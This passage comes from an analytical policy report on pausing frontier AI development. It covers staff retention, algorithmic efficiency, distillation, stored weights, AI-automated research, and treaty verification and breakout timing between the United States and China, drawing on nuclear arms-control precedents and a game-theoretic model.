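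Start-ups lose people in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab began in February 2025 with about 20 former OpenAI employees and raised $2 billion. One co-founder had left for Meta by October, and another co-founder and the chief technology officer went to OpenAI in January 2026, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*.

None of these moves took a researcher out of frontier AI, or out of the United States as far as the reports show. Broader data suggest the same pattern. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps job changes in 2022 and finds Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple at the centre of the American network. When a researcher leaves for a domestic competitor, the company is worse off but the country keeps the skill, and a government planning for a restart would care mostly about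 the country.

If every American developer stopped training frontier models, a researcher who wanted to keep doing it couldn't move to another American developer. Some researchers would move to product work or safety, and others would leave for finance, robotics or science. If the pause were unilateral, frontier training would continue only abroad, and the pausing state might lose experienced staff to its rival. A mutual pause would stop training at the rival's laboratories too, which is one way it would protect the ability to resume better than a unilateral pause.

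#### Movement between the United States and China

The United States depends heavily on researchers from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the United States has kept the top Chinese-origin AI researchers who were already there, but it also finds some signs in limited data that a growing number of talented people are staying in China.

Chinese scientists in general have also become more likely to leave the United States. More than 90% of Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, but the share had fallen to roughly 83% by 2023, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reported that thousands of Chinese researchers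 were leaving because of uncertain funding, American hostility and bigger budgets at home. Both sources cover all of science, so neither shows how many frontier AI engineers have left.

Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports an estimate by the data company Zeki that as many top AI workers now leave the United States as arrive. But Zeki's data exclude China, the country that matters most to this question.

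These trends developed while American laboratories were expanding and paying extremely well. A long unilateral pause would remove one of the main reasons to stay, the chance to work on the best models. The 83% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how many would stay through a pause, and is probably too high.

#### What it would take to keep them

If 15% of a laboratory's staff left each year of a pause (an invented figure), 72% would remain after two years. If only one person understood a critical part of the training process, there would be a 28% chance that this person had left. If two people understood it and decided independently whether to leave, the chance that both had left would be about 8%, and with three people it would be about 2%. Cross-training a few colleagues is therefore very good value compared with what a star researcher costs.

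But people often don't decide independently whether to leave. Thinking Machines hired a group from OpenAI, and when a group leaves together, a lab can lose a skill that seemed safe because many people had it. A government paying to retain researchers would want to track whole teams rather than total headcount. The available headcounts are also far too broad. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) identifies about 1.2 million AI workers in American employment records by searching job titles and descriptions for AI terms. Nobody has published a count of people who could run a frontier pretraining job, but the number must be a tiny fraction of that.

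Keeping researchers during a pause would take money, especially for employees who own shares in their company, since those shares might lose value if the company couldn't release better models. Money might not be enough. The weapons laboratories kept people during the 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium partly by giving them work on rocket engines and safety experiments. An AI laboratory would likewise have to offer serious research with plenty of compute.

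Staff might also oppose resuming. Many have already signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that elite researchers are leading a rebellion at their companies. Researchers who wanted a pause may be the most willing to stay through one, but they could also refuse to help with the restart if they thought the government was ending the pause for bad reasons.

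### Methods that need less compute

Methods improve even when nobody builds a data centre. A better algorithm or better training data lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation. If researchers keep finding such methods during a pause, a violator can do what the limits were meant to prevent with a smaller cluster or in less time.

Estimates of the speed of this progress vary enormously:

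- Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute it took to match a famous 2012 image-recognition model. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which means that the requirement halved every 16 months.
- Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14.
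- Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the requirement was falling about fourfold a year.
- Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got a 16- to 60-fold fall each year, while warning that the quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

The next table shows how each rate would affect the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take China's dedicated training chips about 113 days.

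| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Length of the same run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 40 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 14 days |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 7 days |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold | Less than half a day |

The last row is a reason to doubt extrapolations from any of these numbers. If a training run that once took 113 days took only an afternoon, a small company could make a frontier model, and the trend doesn't have to continue that far.

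#### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Hernandez and Brown studied image recognition, and Ho and colleagues studied pretraining for text. Scher compared the capabilities of finished models, so the result also includes the effects of better data, later stages of training, and distillation. If a cheap model does well because it learned from an expensive one, its low training cost reflects somebody else's spending as well as a better algorithm.

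Scher's figure is for catching up with a capability that already exists, and the compute needed to reach a new capability may fall more slowly. Scher's faster figure is therefore more relevant to a follower approaching the level at which a leader has stopped. A figure nearer Ho and colleagues' is a better guide for a violator trying to go beyond every existing model, since it has nobody to copy.

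The benefit of better methods also depends on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by removing innovations from small models one at a time. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. At small scale, methods have therefore improved far more slowly than the headline rates. This strengthens the case for compute caps, because a violator with a small secret cluster might get little from methods whose main benefits appear at a scale it can't reach.

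It's hard to tell from historical data how much new methods and additional compute each improved the models, because developers adopted both in the same years. A planner would do better to test a policy against a range, say two- to fourfold a year, than to trust any one figure.

#### One discovery and two clocks

Suppose a single method halves the compute a model needs. Suppose also that the violator uses China's dedicated training chips, so its run takes 113 days, and that it gains its advantage when the run ends. The restrained state needs two weeks to restart and another 29 days to train an equal model on a million chips at 20% utilisation. This example is simplified, since both sides would also need time for experiments.

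| Who has the new method | Violator's run | Restrained state's restart and run | Days left for detection and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 113 days | 43 days | 70 |
| Both | 56.5 days | 28.5 days | 28 |
| Violator only | 56.5 days | 43 days | 13.5 |
| Restrained state only | 113 days | 28.5 days | 84.5 |

The method cuts the time available for detection and decision by 60% even when both sides have it. It saves the violator 56.5 days and the restrained state only 14.5, because the side with fewer chips spends longer training and so has more time to save. It also does not shorten the two weeks needed to reconnect and test machines. The restrained state has a reason to keep researching methods during a pause, but it would be better off without any discoveries that reach the violator.

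### How methods and capabilities spread

Publication is the simplest way for methods to spread. Shazeer and seven co-authors introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper, and every developer of large language models has been able to use the design ever since. Papers leave out some of the necessary knowledge, as the bomb-copying programmes found, but a competent AI team can fill many of the gaps by experiment, much faster than a weapons programme could. Laboratories have become more secretive about their best methods, so a follower can learn more from papers about old models than about new ones, and gets the rest from researchers who change jobs.

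A developer that releases an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable chips can then run the model, adapt it or use it as a starting point without knowing how the developer made it. Open models therefore set a minimum for a follower's capability, and no later agreement can lower that minimum because copies are already on machines around the world.

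Distillation gives a follower some of the abilities of a closed model. The follower sends the stronger model a large set of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the steps of reasoning, its model learns to imitate those too. This works very well. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a mid-sized open model trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with DeepSeek's large R1 model. It solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same mid-sized model by trial and error instead.

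Anthropic said in a February 2026 post that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the complaint, but the quick switch suggests how valuable new releases are to a developer trying to catch up.

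If American developers stopped making stronger models but kept serving the ones they had, Chinese developers could keep distilling them until their own models approached the same level. A pause would therefore slow a follower that had relied on copying, but only after it had closed much of the gap. Ending public access would slow the follower sooner, but the American developers would lose the customers whose payments keep their chips running and their staff employed.

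Distillation could help the restrained state as well. If a rival that never joined the pause sold access to a stronger model, the state's laboratories could train their own models on its answers once they resumed work. They couldn't do this with a violator that kept its best model secret.

### What stored weights preserve

A model's weights are easy to store. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. To resume training, engineers also need a more precise copy of each weight and the two running averages that the training software keeps for it. That makes about 12 terabytes, still very little for a company with a data centre. Files don't corrode as warheads do, and anyone can check that a copy is exact.

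A stored model's weights preserve the result of months of training, so on the first day after a pause the laboratory can run the model, sell access to it, use it to write code, or begin improving it. But engineers can't tell from the weights which data helped, which experiments failed, or what they would have to change for a model ten times larger. A laboratory that wants to resume quickly also has to save the data, code, logs and failed experiments, and keep a few people who remember how to use them.

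Software needs upkeep during a pause because code written for one generation of chips may run badly, or not at all, on the next. Someone would have to load the stored models on current machines from time to time and briefly resume training to check that the software still works. This would take little extra work during a pause that allowed inference, because staff would be running many of the same programs every day.

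#### What deleting them would undo

Some advocates of a pause propose deleting the weights of the strongest models, which would force a developer to repeat the training. Repeating the example run would take 145 days on 100,000 chips, but less time as methods improve. If the compute needed kept halving every eight months, the run would take 18 days on the same chips two years later. The team would also know roughly how it had made the old model, so it would skip many of the original experiments.

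Deleting the model would end its help with research and stop rivals from distilling it further, but published methods, open models, the answers rivals had already collected and the skill of the staff would remain. No one could be sure that every copy was gone, because a single drive in a safe would be enough to restore the model, and inspectors would have no reliable way to find it.

If both sides deleted their model weights, both would need longer to return to the frontier, which would give everyone more time to notice a violation. If one side secretly kept a copy, it could start its breakout with the old frontier model, while the side that had deleted honestly would have to retrain one first. A state that cares most about being able to resume would keep its weights and protect them from theft. A state more worried about a breakout might accept a slower recovery for itself in order to slow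 a violator, provided that it trusted the other side's deletion.

### Can AI systems replace the missing people?

If AI systems could do AI research, a laboratory would depend less on keeping its staff during a pause. It could store the systems' weights and later run as many copies as its chips allowed. The stored weights would preserve the systems' research abilities, while human researchers could get out of practice or take jobs with competitors.

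The companies' own figures suggest they are moving quickly in that direction. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

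These numbers come from companies that sell the systems, and they don't measure how independently the systems work. Code is only one part of research, and a person may still have decided what to write and whether the result was good. Anthropic's 26% covers work under human supervision, and the company used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its systems completed successfully, more than half needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

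An outside test found a similar division of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and the agents used Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. Still, the agents lacked a sense of what makes a result worth having, which is close to the judgement that bomb designers said they couldn't write down.

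Even on generous assumptions, today's AI systems would make up for only part of a large loss of staff. Suppose AI does 26% of a laboratory's work without human help and people do the other 74%. If half of those people leave, the rest can do 37% of the original work. With the AI's 26%, the laboratory runs at 63% of its former pace, compared with 50% for a laboratory where people did all the work. The real benefit would probably be smaller at first, because the experienced people most likely to leave also supervise the AI systems.

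This estimate could soon be out of date. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months and may be very different by the end of a two-year pause, unless the pause stops development of the models that would raise it. Planners can't sensibly rely on AI to replace lost researchers today, but they may need to consider that possibility for a pause starting in 2028.

The same systems would also help a violator, perhaps more than they would help a country observing the pause. A restrained country with several large laboratories could lose many people and still have a competent team. A secret programme might struggle to recruit even one such team, because people notice when well-known researchers disappear from public life. If AI did most of the engineering, the programme could manage with a smaller team, and fewer people could reveal it.

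## How long detection and the decision to respond take

A secret programme with few staff has fewer people who might reveal it, so its rival would depend more on monitoring to catch it. Inspectors or intelligence agencies first collect evidence, such as a chip count that doesn't match what a country declared. Analysts then judge whether it points to a serious breach, a small one or a clerical error. The detection delay is the time these two steps take. Political leaders then decide what to do, and the laboratories have to carry out the decision.

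After the Soviet Union announced new nuclear tests in 1961, the United States decided within six days to resume its own, so most of the delay came from restarting the tests. When a violation is ambiguous, judging it and deciding how to respond can take up most of the delay.

### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA schedules inspections based on how quickly a state could use its nuclear material in a bomb. For each kind of material, it estimates a "conversion time", the time needed to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It then sets a "timeliness goal", the longest it wants to take to detect that a state has diverted the material.

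| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary and the goals from the 2001 edition. The agency assumes the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested its methods. The goals determine how often inspectors visit, though the IAEA may accept longer goals for a country it has found to have no undeclared nuclear activities.

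In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Thomas Cochran (2005), a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, finds the estimate of 7–10 days reasonable, because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He therefore thinks the shortest detection goal, one month, is too long, since a state could finish its bomb parts before an inspection was due. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state. Cochran adds that inspections are less frequent than the goals require, because the agency lacks money and member states resist.

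If a state holds material that it can turn into bomb parts in a week, other governments have almost no time to respond, even if they detect the diversion on the first day. More frequent inspections can't solve this problem, so those governments would have to persuade the state not to hold the material in that form.

An AI inspectorate could set its timetable in the same way. In the earlier example, a violator using China's dedicated training chips needed 113 days to train its model, which left the other side 70 days for detection and decision. Monthly inspections may or may not be frequent enough, depending on how reliably each one finds a violation. If inspectors visit every T days, and each visit has an independent chance p of exposing the violation, the average time to detection is

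T × (1/p − 1/2).

The formula subtracts a half because a violation begins, on average, midway between two visits. When the IAEA plans its checks on nuclear accounts, it treats a 90% probability of detection as "high" and 20% as "low". With visits every 30 days, the average delay is 18 days at the high probability and 135 days at the low one. After 135 days, the violator would have had its model for three weeks.

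### The dispute over one Russian missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Russia later developed a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the United States considered a violation. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, about 11 years after the first suspicions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The United States first sees activity that raises concern |
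| End of 2011 | American officials conclude that there is a compliance concern |
| May 2013 | They raise it with Russia |
| July 2014 | They accuse Russia publicly |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| October 2018 | Donald Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
| February 2019 | The United States suspends its participation and gives notice |
| August 2019 | The treaty lapses |

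Most of these dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The officials' 2011 conclusion and their first approach to Russia come from Arms Control Today, which cites *The New York Times*. In early 2014, officials were still reviewing whether Russia had broken the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. That July, Barack Obama informed Vladimir Putin by letter of the American finding, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of violating arms control treaty by testing cruise missile* (2014).

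After concluding internally that Russia had violated the treaty, the United States took more than two and a half years to accuse it publicly and another five to leave the treaty. By then, Russia had already deployed the banned missile.

The evidence was hard to judge. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had tested the missile over a long range from a fixed launcher and over a short range from a mobile one. Each test could have been legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia said the missile flew less than 480 km and complained that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The two governments took their complaints to the treaty's commission in November 2016 but did not resolve them.

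The Americans also had reasons to wait. In 2015 the State Department still thought everyone would be safer if Russia stayed in the treaty and complied. According to the Congressional Research Service, several analysts warned that suspending or leaving arms control agreements might hurt the United States by removing all constraints on Russia's nuclear forces. One more missile type didn't threaten to give Russia a decisive advantage, so a slow response did relatively little harm.

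The 11 years between the first suspicions and the notice of withdrawal are a poor forecast for AI, because a government that feared losing control of the most important technology in the world would surely move faster. To fit that interval into 70 days, it would have to move more than fifty times faster. Kennedy's six-day decision shows that leaders can act quickly, but he was responding to an announcement and a series of nuclear explosions. A forbidden training run would look more like the missile dispute, with the accused government offering an innocent explanation for each piece of evidence. The main causes of the 11-year delay, ambiguous evidence and the value of keeping the agreement, would probably still be present.

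The treaty's six-month notice period alone is longer than the 113-day run. But it need not have delayed an American response, because the United States suspended its participation the day it gave notice.

### What inspectors could check, and how soon

Advance preparation could make an AI violation less ambiguous than the missile. Published proposals disagree about how much new technology this would require.

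Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also help. But most of the methods in their survey need years of research first. One promising device, a secure processor attached to an existing chip to check what it does, might take less than two years to design and test before it could be widely installed.

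They also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done and inspectors check the records, perhaps by repeating some of the work. The inspectors only have to show that any unexplained hours of computing are too few for a forbidden training run.

The share of chip-days that inspectors must account for depends on the size of the country's fleet. The example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 14.5 million chip-days on H100s at 40% utilisation. If China has two million H100-equivalents, they provide 60 million chip-days a month, and inspectors would have to account for 76% of them to rule out one such run within the month. For the 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States, the share is about 97%. If the run could take a whole year, the shares rise to 98% for China and 99.7% for the United States. These calculations assume that all the unexplained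 chips could work together efficiently, which favours the violator. Still, a restrained state that keeps building data centres makes its compliance harder to prove.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can train a large model across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use the same kinds of systems. Under these assumptions, they judge that nobody could reliably verify rules about data-centre computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner.

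Their plan uses cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from data. A string doesn't reveal the data but can later prove that nobody has changed the data. A data centre would produce these strings as it worked. The two governments would also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The inspected country would send its real data there, automated tests would check the data against the rules, and the other country would learn only the result.

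The strings could come from security features already built into some leading AI chips or from new devices on the network that connects them. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might get devices outside the chips built and installed in as little as several months. New features inside chips would take several years to spread, because factories would have to make new chips and operators replace their old ones. They consider human inspectors comparatively quick to organise but not reliable enough to support an agreement alone.

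AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could question employees, examine machines, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing. AI systems would search this material for possible violations. Companies already keep most of these records, so the article argues that inspection requires no new inventions.

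Such inspectors would probably find a large forbidden run in a declared laboratory quickly, because it would appear in several sets of records. They could also see what researchers were trying to do, which a chip count can't show. But "ready" is a strong word for a system that rival states have never tried with each other. The governments would have to recruit people who understood frontier research, clear them for access and agree on what they could report. The article gives no timetable for this.

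Whether a verification system takes three months or three years to develop has little effect on response time, provided it exists before restraint begins. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. If the two countries waited for an agreement before starting this work, they might have to rely on chip counts and human inspectors during the agreement's first years.

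### Secrets and targets

Inspectors who can detect a violation early will probably learn other things too. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. The transparency needed to assure each side that the other is complying can also expose weaknesses that help an enemy attack or gain an advantage. If reliable monitoring would reveal too much, a government may reject an agreement even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

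A complete register of AI data centres would help inspectors, but also anyone planning to bomb them. Schelling raised a similar concern about inspected missile stores, as Iran has about the IAEA. Most large data centres are already easy to find, so their locations alone may reveal little. Information about which ones serve the military, or how their security works, would be far more sensitive.

AI Frontiers replies that trade secrets already leak. Researchers publish and change employers, spies can recruit staff, and governments can break into networks, so a country that refused inspection and raced ahead would have trouble keeping its methods to itself. This is a reasonable answer to a company worried about competitors, but less so to an intelligence agency running secret work on the same machines. Even for trade secrets, inspectors with permission to read the code might learn more than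 spies do, and faster.

That extra knowledge could leave the restrained state less time to detect a breach and decide how to respond. Suppose only that state has a method that halves the compute needed for training. In the earlier example, it then has 84.5 days. If the rival learns the method through inspections, that falls to 28 days. The inspections would have to shorten detection by more than eight weeks to make up for the leak. They might well do that if the alternative were no monitoring, but probably not if a less intrusive system could already detect a breach within a month.

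The neutral data centre is meant to avoid this choice by returning only a verdict, but it still has to convince both governments that nobody has tampered with it. States might also insist on a delay between the computing and the check, so that sensitive information is older when it leaves their control. Each day of this delay would add a day to detection. Harack and colleagues list its length among the matters for negotiation.

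### How much compute could stay hidden

Inspections of declared sites don't reveal undeclared chips. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China regulate AI jointly. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay by a contributor to the plan, reports that the group thinks the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in very large data centres whose power supplies are easy to spot, and records from chip designers and manufacturers would help to locate the rest. Both governments would also audit the factories to ensure that new chips went only to approved sites. According to the essay, the technology for monitoring those sites would probably take one to two years.

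A separate median estimate from within the group is that a single competent, secret Chinese programme could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The group thinks an American programme could probably divert a similar share, but has studied that case less.

These are forecasters' judgements about an inspection system that doesn't exist. The 98.5% also depends on records and cooperation that outsiders lack today. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 6.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, more than four times the share left untraced in Plan A's forecast. Audits might narrow that range a great deal, but it seems safer to treat 98.5% as a target than to assume it will be reached.

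A small percentage can still be a lot of computing power. At the end of 2025, 0.5% of the world's stock of AI chips was about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the example run in 145 days. The essay applies the 98.5% to China's own chips as well. If China has two million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 30,000, and the same run would take 16 months on those chips alone.

The essay nevertheless reports that a programme using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both calculations can be right because they have different end points. A single model trained on 5 × 10²⁶ operations might not give its owner a great advantage, especially if the inspected laboratories could keep improving their own models, as they can in Plan A. The secret programme would still have to automate its own research with far fewer chips than its rivals. Under a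 complete pause, the rivals' models would not improve. The decade estimate therefore supports Plan A's particular kind of slowdown, and planners shouldn't use it as the breakout time for every agreement.

### False alarms

Any monitoring system sensitive enough to catch small violations will sometimes raise a false alarm about a country that is complying. In its statistical checks for missing nuclear material, the IAEA usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. At 5% per check, a compliant country checked once a month has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm within two years. A government that resumed AI development at the first alarm would probably end a sound agreement.

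Requiring two alarms in a row reduces that probability to about 5%, but costs another month. Suppose that before any inspection there is a 2% chance that the rival is cheating, and that each monthly check has a 90% chance of catching a violation and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a violation begins midway between two checks and every check then raises an alarm, the evidence builds up like this:

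| Days since the violation began | Alarms in a row | Chance that the violation is real |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 27% |
| 45 | 2 | 87% |
| 75 | 3 | 99% |

After one alarm, the rival is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. A third alarm would persuade almost anyone, but it arrives five days after the 70-day window closes. If both sides have the method that halves the compute needed, the window shrinks to 28 days, and the government has to decide on the first alarm alone.

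The calculation treats each check as independent. But a faulty sensor or a wrong register entry could cause the same false alarm every month, so three alarms from one system would justify less confidence than the table shows. A second kind of evidence, such as an interview or a satellite image, would often be more useful than repeating the same test, and might take less than a month to get.

How certain a government needs to be depends on what it fears. If C is the cost of wrongly ending a sound agreement and L is the cost of letting a real violation succeed, it should resume when the chance of a violation exceeds

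C / (C + L).

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the government should wait for the second alarm. If a successful violation would do four times as much harm, the threshold falls to 20%, and the first alarm is enough. Leaders who believe that AI could give a rival a permanent advantage will therefore tend to act on weak evidence. C may also be larger than they think, because ending the agreement would bring back the dangers that led them to slow down.

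Governments don't always have to wait for proof of a violation. The IAEA counts a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible "anomaly", an observable condition that might result from diversion of nuclear material or that prevents the agency from ruling it out. The agency can therefore raise the alarm before it finds that any material is missing. Such a rule would help governments respond sooner to a country that blocked a visit to gain time, but a country that was complying might also close a site to protect military secrets.

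A restrained state could use the time between alarms to prepare its restart, and stop if the suspicion proved false. This would shorten the restart delay, but the rival might notice the preparations and mistake them for a breakout. American officials put off drilling new test holes in 1961 for a similar reason.

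## A model in which the time to respond shrinks during a pause

If two countries keep a pause, their best models stay as they are, but their data centres may keep growing. If they do, a country that starts cheating in the second year has far more chips than it would have had in the first, so its rival has less time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint that appeared in November, calculates how much less. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, first works out how long a follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped, and then whether two governments with that much time to respond would both choose to keep an agreement.

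### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan puts the best models of both countries on one scale of capability and calls the difference between them the gap, G. The follower closes the gap in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Once the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

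dG/dt = −(a + δG).

The follower needs 1/(a + δG) months to advance one unit, and this time gets longer as the gap gets smaller. Adding up the times from the starting gap down to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries advance one unit a month and the leader is six units, or six months, ahead. The follower gets 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, so δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, and δG/a is 4. If the leader halts, the follower needs 7.5 × ln 5 = 12.1 months to catch up, twice the original lead. It covers about four units in the first six months. By then it has much less left to copy and has slowed to less than half its old pace, so the last two units take another six months. A follower that advanced one unit a month entirely through its own research would keep that pace and catch up in six months.

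A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. If the leader in the example drops to half speed, the gap settles at 2.25 units. But the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, so if the leader later stopped completely, it would be caught much sooner.

The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan takes the middle of the first range and calculates how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion at the time of the halt for the catch-up time to be twice the lead. The share is about 80% (81% in the full model). It would be 94% with a four-month lead and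 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share. Gan infers it by assuming that the borrowed estimates are right and that diffusion works as the formula describes.

The formula also gives a way to compare export controls with better protection of secrets. When the catch-up time is twice the lead, a 10% cut in the follower's own research and a 10% cut in diffusion each add about 0.6 months, so a government would do best to cut whichever is easier.

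### Why the time shrinks when nobody cheats

In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its data centres grow. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is close to the recent growth of the largest training runs. Research doesn't speed up as fast as that. Gan assumes that a country needs four times the compute to double its pace, so research capacity doubles once a year. The follower's monthly progress is then

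a × 2^(t/12) × r + δG,

where t is the number of months since the pause began. The factor r allows for better AI systems making research more productive. It matters little here, because it rises only slightly while the follower closes a six-month gap.

G stays the same while both countries comply, but a violator that starts a year into the pause has four times as much compute and twice the research capacity as one that starts when the pause begins. The table gives the resulting catch-up times for the simple example, with a doubled and then doubled again in the formula, and for Gan's full model.

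| Months into the pause when the breakout begins | Follower's own research, relative to the start | Catch-up time in the simple example (months) | Catch-up time in Gan's model (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 8.2 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.74 |

Gan treats the catch-up time as the breakout time, so the response window is the catch-up time minus the restart delay. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a violation would find it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models would be the same.

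Other researchers had already raised this problem in connection with the AI Futures Project's Plan A, and the AI Futures Project itself warns that compute left unused under an agreement is "dry tinder", which could fuel a very fast advance once the agreement ends. Plan A lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that every tenfold increase would make AI's improvement of itself about five times faster, so a breakdown in 2033 would set off an advance some 25 times faster than one at the start. Gan assumes that a tenfold increase in compute makes research only about three times faster, so the time to respond shrinks more slowly in Gan's model than Forethought's estimate implies. The two analyses agree that the time shrinks, but this isn't strong evidence, because both start from the same scenario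 and assume that AI systems will soon do most AI research.

### When both governments would keep the agreement

Having time to respond doesn't guarantee that a rival will pause. In the second part of the paper, each government chooses to pause or to advance, and its payoff depends on what the other does. Gan gives a country 1 point for surviving and 4 more for strategic control, roughly the power to decide how events turn out. If both countries pause or both advance, each gets half of the control. A country loses 0.8 points for advancing and 0.2 for pausing. In a catastrophe, it gets no points for survival or control, but the deduction still applies.

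| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival never responds (T) | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both advance (R) | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses or advances. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

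Monitoring can change the result if three conditions hold. First, a country that catches its rival must want to restart, which means R must be greater than S. Here R is 1.0 and S is 0.6. Restarting wins back half the control, worth 2 points, and the country has a 60% chance of surviving to use it, so the expected gain is 1.2. Subtracting 0.6 for the added development and 0.2 for the extra 20% risk to the country's survival leaves the 0.4 difference between R and S.

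Cheating also has to be unattractive. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a violation, and w the response window in months. A violation escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). The violator then gets T, and otherwise the other side restarts and the violator gets R. Complying is at least as good as this gamble when

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

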